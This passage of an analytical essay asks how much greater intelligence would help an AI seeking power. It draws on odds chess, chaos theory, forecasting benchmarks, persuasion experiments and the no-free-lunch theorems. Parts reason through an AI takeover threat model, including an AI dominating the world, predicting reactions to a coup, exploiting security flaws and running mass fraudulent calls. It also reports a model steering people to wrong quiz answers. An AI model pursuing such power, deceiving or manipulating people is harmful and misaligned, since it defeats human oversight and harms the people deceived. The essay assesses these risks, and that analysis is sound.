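where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76%, 400 gives 91% and 800 gives 99%.

These gaps add up, so the number of 400-point steps between a beginner and the best known player measures how much room a game leaves for skill. Noughts and crosses leaves hardly any, because either player can force a draw. A child can learn how, and even a superintelligence could then only draw with that child. Chess and Go have many steps, and the best humans turned out to be well below the top. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, 4–1. The following year AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0.

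Luck reduces the advantage of greater skill. If a coin toss settled half of all games, a player who won all the others would still win only 75% on average. Over many games, though, even a small advantage is likely to decide who wins more. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each game has an 82% chance of winning more than half of 100 games, and a 99.9% chance of winning more than half of 1,001. A small advantage therefore helps a trader who makes thousands of bets far more than a general who fights one battle.

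### Chess without a queen

A machine trying to dominate the world would start with far fewer resources than its opponents. Odds games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, are therefore a closer comparison than games between equal sides. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, have built versions of it that specialise in odds games. In a normal game, each side starts with 39 points of material by the usual count, which excludes the king and values a queen at 9, a rook at 5 and a knight at 3.

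Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results of three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players. The last column of the table shows the rating lead that each score implies under the Elo formula.

| Opponent | Missing piece | Time per player | Leela's result | Implied lead |
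|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | 280 points |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 | 340 points |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 | 130 points |
| Nakamura | Queen | Bullet (even faster) | Drawn match | 0 |

Starting without a rook instead of a knight seems to have lowered Leela's performance against Nakamura by about 200 rating points. That estimate is rough, because the matches were short and Leela had better hardware for the rook match. Nakamura had expected the bigger handicap to matter more.

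An engine that is a rook down can't beat an opponent who plays perfectly, so it wins by making mistakes more likely. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. The engine Leela often gives away more pawns to complicate the game, even though this makes its position even worse in theory.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the chess engine Leela won 18 games after starting without a rook. Everyone who beat it played with an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with 90–92%. Most of the players' losses came from complications that a master can usually work out given enough time, not from obvious blunders.

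The advantage therefore depends largely on how much time the human has. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Humans needed more than 70 moves on average to win, and an extra second per move helped them a great deal. The report estimates that the bot plays blitz at about 2800 on Lichess's scale, so that strong grandmasters can beat it but average ones can't. At classical speed, where players have hours, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a match in which Leela started each game without a knight. According to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Leela scored evenly without its king's knight but struggled without its queen's knight.

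So greater skill can make up for a serious shortage of resources, especially when the opponent has little time to think. But a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, however skilled. Odds chess also favours the engine in ways that a struggle for power would not. Leela's opponents can't add pieces, change the rules or switch it off, and it can practise over millions of games in which losing does no harm.

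### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Chess players can see the whole board, and nothing on it moves by chance. Much of the world is harder to predict, and some of it is chaotic, so small errors in knowledge of the present grow exponentially until a forecast is useless. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos places limits on some abilities that no amount of intelligence could overcome.

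Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. The forecast stays useful for

useful time = 2 days × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because errors double about every two days and a thousand is about ten doublings. Another 20 days would need measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. At some point, quantum uncertainty about atoms rules out any further improvement.

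A pinball's path quickly becomes impossible to predict. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's work, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces the uncertainty is 244 million times larger, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as a bumper, and no computer could predict the path any further.

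The practical limit on forecasting is sometimes further away than it seems. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of weather simulations at about ten days. In October 2026, MIT News' *A First Look At The U.S. Midterm Election Day Weather Forecast* highlighted an MIT AI tool that could extend that range beyond two weeks. Forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its path, which is why we know July will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems even the statistics shift unpredictably.

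Heninger and Johnson's *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) concludes that both chaotic and predictable processes occur in humans at every scale, from molecules to whole societies. It rejects the strong claim that all human behaviour is unpredictable in the long run. Heninger and Johnson think the remaining unpredictability might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate someone precisely over a long period.

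Several critics accept the mathematics but not the conclusion about ability. One reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the ball's unpredictability does not show the limit of skill at pinball, even for humans, because the calculation leaves out the player. Another reader, commenting on a copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, argued that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* grants that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that these limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

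The critics are right that acting on a system can take much less foresight than predicting it. An error that doubles every two days grows by about 41% in one day. Someone who can measure and correct the system every morning only has to deal with one day's growth at a time, and doesn't need a forecast for next month. Drivers stay in their lane the same way, without knowing where the steering wheel will be in ten minutes.

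This works only for someone who can see what is happening and has enough influence to change it. Nobody can do that with the weather. In politics, an AI would already need some of the power it was trying to gain, which is partly why Hanania thought a takeover would be too hard. Chaos also limits both sides in a conflict. If nobody can forecast more than five days ahead, a side that can forecast four days still has an advantage over one that can forecast two.

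### Forecasting world events

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI can far surpass people at only a few real-world mental tasks, a claim that can be tested against this evidence. They think machines dominate chess because humans are slow, and that speed matters little in most other work. In some areas, they argue, chance makes a large share of errors unavoidable, and people already perform close to the limit.

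They name two such areas. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

Human forecasters differ in skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that experts' political and economic predictions were barely better than chance, but he later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

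Superforecasters are bright but rarely geniuses. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that ordinary volunteers in a large forecasting tournament did better than about 70% of the public on tests of intelligence and knowledge, and superforecasters did better than about 80%. Those positions correspond to IQs of about 108 and 113, and the second is close to the median Swedish chief executive's 114. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of roughly 0.2 between intelligence-test scores and accuracy among the tournament's forecasters, so intelligence helps, but too little for the most intelligent forecaster to reliably be the most accurate. The volunteers were mostly graduates, and their narrower range of ability probably lowered the correlation.

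#### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its scale runs from the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not):

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always said 50% would score 50, and one who was always certain and always right would score 100. Harford reports that in autumn 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special preparation just over 61.

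Much of the gap between 69 and 100 may be impossible to close, however skilled the forecaster. If every question concerned an event with a true chance of 89%, a forecaster who knew that chance exactly would still score only about 69, because 11% of the events would not happen. If the true chances were all 95%, the best possible score would be 78. Nobody knows how uncertain the real questions were, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether superforecasters are close to the best possible score.

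In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions more often concern one-off events. The other questions come from data series such as share prices, and suit machines better because looking up many figures helps to answer them.

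Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human scores date from July 2024, and the institute itself says its statistical adjustment for different questions gets less reliable over time. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments showed that teams do better.

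The company also suspects that AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price on a prediction platform, and one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all the entrants up to August. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price they were shown. None clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the humans had not shown that they could beat the market on these questions either.

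#### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a test that avoids most of these problems, described in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). Ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. They had three days for each question, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see the humans' answers. Metaculus formed its bot team from the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection.

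On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome and *p* is the probability the professionals gave. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the latest season.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the professionals' |
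|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | About 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | About 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | About 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | About 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | About 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Almost 100% |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be slightly better. Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weaker bots lowered its score.

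Open tournaments show similar results. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer competition. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. He now thinks the models' main advantage is thoroughness. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take him a week, and for one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

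Claims of AI superiority deserve less trust when the forecasts were tested on events that had already happened. *AI Forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests. Humans can still forecast better than a betting market in some cases. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the Polymarket betting site 0.101 (lower is better), with one race undecided. But 16 races is a small sample, especially since a single national swing could affect them, and the comparison included no AI system.

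Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, as AI has caught up with trained humans but has not clearly passed them. Their explanation, that the human level is close to the limit, is less certain. If it is right, AI scores should now flatten out, and Astral Codex Ten expects another year or two of results to settle the matter. The latest two seasons can't settle it, because the change between them was well within the range of chance.

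Humans and machines have reached almost the same accuracy, which may mean that both have reached the highest accuracy possible. The similarity could also arise because AI systems learn from human writing and often see market prices that reflect human judgement.

A system that is only as accurate as human forecasters can still be more useful, because it is faster and costs less. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten paid one system $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, while a team of superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. A government or company with such a system could ask it thousands of questions that it would never have put to people.

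### Persuasion

Persuasion matters more directly to power than forecasting does. Experiments on persuasion also help show how much an AI would gain by adapting what it says to each listener, a question the study of managers' IQs left open.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, reports the largest experiments. Almost 77,000 people in Britain took part in three studies. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The discussions covered 707 issues, and the researchers compared the results with those of control groups that no model had tried to persuade.

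Across the conditions, conversations shifted people's views by about 9 points on average. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted them by about 16 points, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at first. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made the models more persuasive:

- Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%.
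- Instructions on how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence worked best.
- Ten times as much computing power in a model's original training added about 1.6 points.
- Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The last result suggests that an AI's main advantage in persuasion would not be tailoring what it says to each listener. The models persuaded people mainly by quickly producing many relevant claims, which few humans can do in conversation. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. As with better weather measurements, returns diminish, and each equal gain in persuasiveness takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. At that rate, a model would need a millionfold increase in computing power to add about 10 points, though better training methods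 could achieve the same gain with less.

These experiments did not compare the models with human persuaders, but an earlier study did. Hackenburg and colleagues tested messages written by GPT-4, a 2023 model, and by human persuasion experts on 4,955 Americans. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts' overall and more persuasive on some issues.

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that changing someone's opinion in a survey is very different from making them act against their own interests, since a participant loses nothing by agreeing with a claim. In one evaluation they discuss, the most a model tried to obtain was a £20 bonus for charity, and people often give to charity anyway.

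Philipp Schoenegger, Francesco Salvi and colleagues came closer to a real test in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. The model was better than the human persuaders at steering people to both right and wrong answers, and those it misled earned less.

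This meets part of Narayanan and Kapoor's condition, since the participants lost money by complying. But the sums were small, and the participants thought they were choosing the correct answer. Getting someone to misjudge their interests is easier than getting them to sacrifice those interests knowingly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. These experiments don't fully support that claim about persuasion. They show a 2024 model beating people with a financial motive but no special training at low-stakes deception. No one has yet tested a model against trained persuaders where complying would mean a serious sacrifice.

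A system that talks to many people at once might not need unusual skill at persuasion. If a fraudulent request works on one person in 10,000, a human swindler who makes ten calls a day would wait almost three years, on average, for a success. A system that made ten million calls would succeed about 1,000 times. Human swindlers already rely partly on finding the few people who will respond, so an average effect across all participants is a poor guide to what the most susceptible would do.

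### What gives a task a high ceiling

Heninger and Johnson, like Hanania, separate tasks that are too easy to leave room for improvement on human performance, such as noughts and crosses, from tasks that are too hard for anyone, such as forecasting the weather on a particular day next year. Human results alone may not show how much room for improvement is left. Before computers, two grandmasters who drew most of their games might have seemed close to perfect.

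The best guide to how much greater intelligence would help is why people fail. Chess players lose because they overlook things on the board that a better thinker can find. Forecasters fail partly for the same reason, which would explain why research and teamwork help, but also because nothing anyone could find out today would settle the answer. More intelligence removes only the first kind of error. Fast feedback also raises the level a system can reach, because the system can try a million chess positions in the time it takes to learn the result of one election.

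How much a skilled competitor can win also depends on the opponents' mistakes. Astral Codex Ten describes an entrepreneur whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He said it could not multiply the money by that much again, because it had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems had started to compete for the rest. There were fewer bad bets left to exploit, although the AI's forecasts had not become worse.

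A struggle for power would include tasks of both kinds. Finding a security flaw in a computer system is much like chess, since the flaw is already in the code and an attacker can often test an idea within seconds. Predicting how an army, a public and several foreign governments will react to a coup is closer to forecasting the weather, except that the plotters can respond to events as they happen.

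## The no-free-lunch theorem and its conditions

Chollet's argument against general intelligence relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Judging his argument requires knowing exactly what the theorem assumes.

### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the version for search. The searcher has no description of the problem and can learn about it only by trying things, like a chemist who tests one mixture after another to find the most effective drug. The set-up is as follows:

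- X is a finite set of points to try, such as all the possible mixtures.
- Y is a finite set of values, such as cure rates.
- A problem is a function f that gives every point in X a value in Y. With |X| points and |Y| values, there are |Y|^|X| such functions.
- A method a chooses each new point on the basis of the points and values so far, and never tries the same point twice.
- V(f, m, a) is the sequence of values that method a obtains in its first m probes of f.
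- c is any rule that turns such a sequence into a score, such as the highest value found so far.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem as a count. For any two methods a and b, any number of probes m, any scoring rule c and any score k,

Σ δ(k, c(V(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(V(f, m, b)))

where both sums run over all functions f, and δ is 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side is the number of functions on which a method scores exactly k. Since this number is the same for every k, the two methods have the same average score and also the same spread of scores. This holds even if one of them chooses points at random, or moves towards low values when the aim is to find a high one.

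The theorem can be proved by running a method until it has tried every point and listing the values in the order they appear. Anyone who knows the method can work out the function from this list, because the first point is fixed in advance, its value determines the second point, those two values determine the third, and so on. Two different functions therefore can't produce the same list. There are |Y|^|X| functions and the same number of possible lists, so each list appears exactly once. This is true of every method, so all methods produce the same lists over the whole set of functions and differ only in which function produces which list. A method that makes random choices is equivalent to choosing a deterministic method at random, so the result covers it too.

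In the theorem, Wolpert and Macready count only the points a search method tests, not its computing time, so a method that takes a year to choose each point ranks equal to one that takes a second.

### Three points and eight functions

The smallest useful case has three points in a row, each with the value 0 or 1, and a searcher who wants to find a 1. In the table, method A checks the points from left to right. Method B starts in the middle, then checks the left end if the middle is 1 and the right end if it is 0.

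| Function (left, middle, right) | Values in the order A finds them | A's probes to the first 1 | Values in the order B finds them | B's probes to the first 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | None found | 000 | None found |
| 001 | 001 | 3 | 010 | 2 |
| 010 | 010 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 | 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 001 | 3 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

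The two columns of values contain the same eight lists in a different order. Both methods find a 1 on the first probe in four of the eight cases and within two probes in six of the eight, and no other method could do better or worse.

The two methods still differ in how often they win and by how much. A is two probes faster than B on the function 100 and one probe faster on one other function. B is one probe faster on three functions, which balances A's lead. Wolpert and Macready call such a difference a head-to-head distinction. The theorem allows one method to win less often than another but by larger margins.

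Now suppose the searcher knows that the values never decrease from left to right. Only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. A method that starts at the right end finds a 1 on its first probe in three of the four cases, compared with one case for a method that starts at the left end. If the right end holds a 0, there is no 1 anywhere, so the search can stop after one probe either way.

This advantage is reversed on the functions that the searcher has ruled out. On 010, 100, 101 and 110, starting at the right succeeds immediately in one case and starting at the left in three, so each succeeds immediately on four of the eight functions overall. If the excluded functions never occur, the searcher keeps its advantage.

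### The exact condition

In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found exactly which sets of functions make all methods equal, provided every function in the set is equally likely. The set must be closed under permutation, which means that if it contains a function, it also contains every rearrangement of that function's values among the points. The set of non-decreasing functions fails this test because it contains 001 but not 010. The set 001, 010 and 100 passes, and any method has a one-in-three chance of finding the 1 on its first probe.

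Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the sets that pass. Functions that are rearrangements of one another have to be included or excluded together. In the three-point case they form four groups, according to how many 1s they contain, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 closed sets, not counting the empty one. The eight functions can form 255 non-empty sets in all. In general, the share of non-empty sets that are closed is

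(2^C − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1)

where C, the number of groups, is the number of ways to choose |X| items from |X| + |Y| − 1. The share shrinks extremely fast. With values of 0 or 1, it is about 6% for three points, one in 2,114 for four, and roughly 4 in 10⁷⁵ for eight.

This count is limited evidence about real problems, because nobody picks a set of them by drawing functions at random. The few closed sets might be the ones that matter. Igel and Toussaint raise this objection and answer it with a more convincing argument than the count. In most real problems, some points are neighbours and the value can change only by a limited amount between them. For example, a hiking path might rise or fall by at most a metre per step, although its highest point is 100 metres above its lowest. Rearranging the heights could put the highest point next to the lowest, which would break the limit, so the set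 of such paths is not closed. A similar argument works for a limit on the number of valleys. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025), a recent example from applied mathematics, considers functions that are sums of terms with two variables each. It shows that rearranging the values of such a function can produce one that no such sum can express.

If some functions are more likely than others, all methods tie only when functions that are rearrangements of each other are equally likely. Igel and Toussaint proved this too, and showed that a randomly chosen set of probabilities has no chance of meeting the condition. But breaking the condition guarantees only that some method beats another by some measure, perhaps very slightly, which they call a free appetizer rather than a free lunch.

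Two further conditions matter less. First, the set of points must be finite. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that the theorem fails for functions on the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. But digital computers store numbers with limited precision, so anything they search is finite. Second, methods must not revisit points. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorem fails for methods that do, but Wolpert and Macready avoid this problem by counting only distinct probes.

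### The theorem for learning

A year before the search theorem appeared, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gave a similar result for learning from examples. Loosely stated, given any two learning algorithms, each outperforms the other on the same number of problems.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version. X is now a finite set of inputs, such as images of handwriting, Y is a set of labels, such as letters, and f gives each input its correct label. The algorithm A receives the correct labels for some of the inputs, the training set T, and has to guess the rest. Its error, L(A, f, T), is the share of inputs outside T that it labels wrongly. If P(f) is the probability that f is the correct labelling, and all labellings are equally likely, then for every algorithm and every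 training set

Σ P(f) × L(A, f, T) = (|Y| − 1) / |Y|

With two labels the expected error is 50%, and with ten it is 90%, which is what blind guessing would achieve.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds, disliked them all, and wants to predict whether they will like the other two. There are four possible outcomes for those two. Whatever the person predicts, both predictions are right in one outcome, only one is right in two, and neither is right in the remaining one. The average error across the four outcomes is a half, so tasting the first six kinds has not improved the predictions.

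The result depends on treating all four possibilities as equally likely, whatever happened before. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under the same assumption, a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that giving all labellings the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that every algorithm fails.

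They conclude, more narrowly, that any algorithm that learns from data alone must have an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that lead it to favour some explanations of its data over others. Six bad bowls are evidence that a seventh will be bad only if you already expect similar bowls to taste similar. A bias that helps on some problems hurts on others, so no such algorithm is best on all problems.

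Many standard algorithms get part of their bias from the researcher, who supplies a set of candidate rules, such as all straight lines, along with the data. The algorithm then picks the candidate that fits the data best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that mathematicians can justify this procedure relative to the candidates, and can show that it makes more sense than picking the candidate that fits worst. This doesn't establish that any of the candidates is close to the truth, which depends on the problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the problems people care about share a lot of structure and that neural networks' biases fit it well.

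### When simpler problems are likelier

One very general bias is to expect simple patterns. Computer scientists measure the simplicity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, while a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs one about a million bits long. Under what they call the universal distribution, the probability of f is proportional to

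2^(−K(f))

so each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability. This is roughly what would happen if someone wrote a program by tossing coins and used whatever function came out.

Under this assumption, Lattimore and Hutter proved that some algorithm has an expected error below 50% on problems with two labels, if there are enough inputs and only a fixed number are missing from the training set. But they call the result "extremely weak". Their algorithm gains an advantage only when every training label is 1. It then guesses 1 for the rest, which works because the function that is 1 everywhere is simple enough to keep a noticeable share of the probability.

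They get much better results from an algorithm that always picks the simplest function consistent with the training data. It does well on any problem with a short description if the training examples are varied enough. Suppose the inputs are the 16 four-digit strings of 0s and 1s, and the correct label is the first digit. If the training set consists of the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule is probably "always 0", which is wrong for all the others. If coin tosses decide which strings go into the training set, the algorithm will very likely find the right rule. (The example would have to be larger to give reliable results, since the complexity of short strings depends on the programming language.) No computer can run the algorithm exactly, because no program can always find the shortest description. Still, it shows that one bias can work for many kinds of problems, as long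 as they have structure.

Search benefits less from the assumption that simpler functions are more likely. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) proved in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that, under this assumption, some search methods beat others once the search space is large enough. But for every method, the expected number of probes needed to find the highest value still grows in proportion to the number of points, so no method can beat random search by more than a constant factor as the space grows.

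The obstacle is a class of functions that are simple to describe but hard to search. Each has the value 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. In a space of a million points, describing one takes about 20 bits to locate the 1, plus a fixed number to specify the kind of function. But each 0 rules out only the point probed, so finding the 1 takes about 500,000 probes on average, whatever the method. Because these functions are so simple, the universal distribution gives them together a share of the probability that never falls below some fixed level as the space grows, which is enough to make the average search time grow with the space.

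Simplicity helps someone learning a rule to predict most of its values, but someone searching for a hidden object may need the one value that breaks the pattern. For example, cleverness doesn't help anyone guess a password if its owner chose it at random.

Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating the limit, because the constants are probably tiny. For a search method that takes 100 bits to describe, their first proof gives a minimum number of probes of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the number of points in the space, which is less than one probe until the space has about 10³⁰ points. A constant-factor advantage over random search could therefore be enormous in practice, and the proof doesn't show how large it is for the problems people want to solve.

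### Why some contests escape

All these results that show one algorithm outperforming another assume that some problems are more likely than others. Wolpert and Macready showed in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that this assumption is unnecessary in certain contests. They studied self-play, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, in which players train together to produce a champion that then faces an opponent.

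In their example, the champion has two moves, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The champion's payoff for each combination is either ½ or 1, which gives 16 possible games, all equally likely. The opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the champion, so a move is worth the smaller of its two payoffs. Suppose that in training, the first move earned ½ against one reply and the second move earned 1 against one reply. The first move is then worth ½, whatever its other payoff is. The second is worth ½ or 1 with equal probability, or ¾ on average, so the champion should choose the second move.

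The same calculation can be done for all 16 games, with training testing one reply to each move. A champion who chooses the move with the better training result averages 11/16, and one who chooses the other move averages 9/16. The first champion does better on average even though all the games are equally likely.

The theorem fails here because the score depends on something other than the payoffs seen in training. In ordinary search, observing one value gives no information about the others, but in the contest one bad reply is enough to show that a move is poor, without testing the opponent's other replies. The advantage does not require a perfect opponent. In the case with training payoffs of ½ and 1, Wolpert and Macready found that the second move stayed ¼ ahead when the opponent knew only a quarter of the payoffs.

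The exception is narrow. Wolpert and Macready found that the theorem still holds for typical evolution in nature, where species adapt to one another but nobody selects a champion for a final match. Lehre and Lin narrowed the exception further in *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation*. They considered games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and exactly one pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own move. If the aim is to find that pair, and the set of possible games is closed under reordering of each player's moves, all algorithms need the same number of look-ups on average. So whether a contest escapes the theorem depends on what counts as success. The exception also does not explain why AlphaGo Zero plays so well, since the theorem never implied that all methods would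 play a single, highly structured game like Go equally well.

### Wolpert's later reading

Wolpert returned to the subject more than 20 years later. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that the theorems do not recommend treating all problems as equally likely. He regards the equal weighting as a tool for studying how methods and problems fit together. The more basic result, in his view, is that

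expected score of a method = Σ P(f) × (the method's score on f)

where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. The probabilities describe the world and the scores describe the method, and a method does well when its high scores fall on the likely problems. In the three-point example, each non-decreasing function has a probability of ¼, and starting at the right end succeeds on three of them, so the expected score is ¾. Decades of research on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, have presumably produced methods that fit the versions people want to solve.

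Wolpert argues that the theorems still matter even though real problems are not all equally likely, because all methods tie again when averaged over every possible assignment of probabilities to problems. He would therefore give little weight to Igel and Toussaint's finding that the theorem's exact condition almost never holds. That finding shows that some methods are better than others for the problems we face, but not which ones. He similarly replies to Lattimore and Hutter that their results follow from their assumption that short programs are more likely, which is consistent with the theorem.

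Both sides have a point, but a searcher may need only a rough idea of a function's structure for one method to be better than another. If someone knows only that the three values either never fall or never rise from left to right, but not which, six functions are possible. Probing the two ends finds a 1 in five of them, while probing the left end and the middle finds one in four. With no knowledge of the structure, neither method would be better.

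Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each algorithm on the rest, and keeps the one that predicts the held-back part best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst. The learning theorem implies that it does just as well over all possible problems. No scientist would use it, and Wolpert doesn't recommend it. He infers that scientists must be relying on some assumption about the world when they prefer theories that have predicted well so far, and says that nobody has stated this assumption mathematically. He speculates that a head-to-head distinction, like the one between methods A and B, might eventually justify cross-validation without any such assumption.

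## Does the theorem rule out general superiority?

Chollet draws a much stronger conclusion from the theorem than Wolpert does. He wrote in his 2017 essay that the theorem proves there is no such thing as general intelligence. On this view, intelligence makes sense only relative to a particular problem. Humans are good at being human, just as octopuses are good at being octopuses. If Chollet is right, an AI could be better than people at particular things but never better in general.

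The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the theorem as a trivial fact about random problems and wrote that citing it to show the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". Yudkowsky quotes this remark in his reply for MIRI.

Yudkowsky's own answer uses coin flips. Suppose a predictor knows only that a coin may be biased. After M heads and N tails, an old formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next flip is heads as

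(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 2/3.

If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, Laplace's rule would be useless, but using it would do little harm. One way to score a predictor is to count the bits needed to record the flips using its predictions, where fewer is better. A predictor that always gives 50% needs 1,000 bits for 1,000 flips. Laplace's rule needs about 1,004 on average if the coin is fair, but only about 846 if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, even though the rule starts with no information about the bias.

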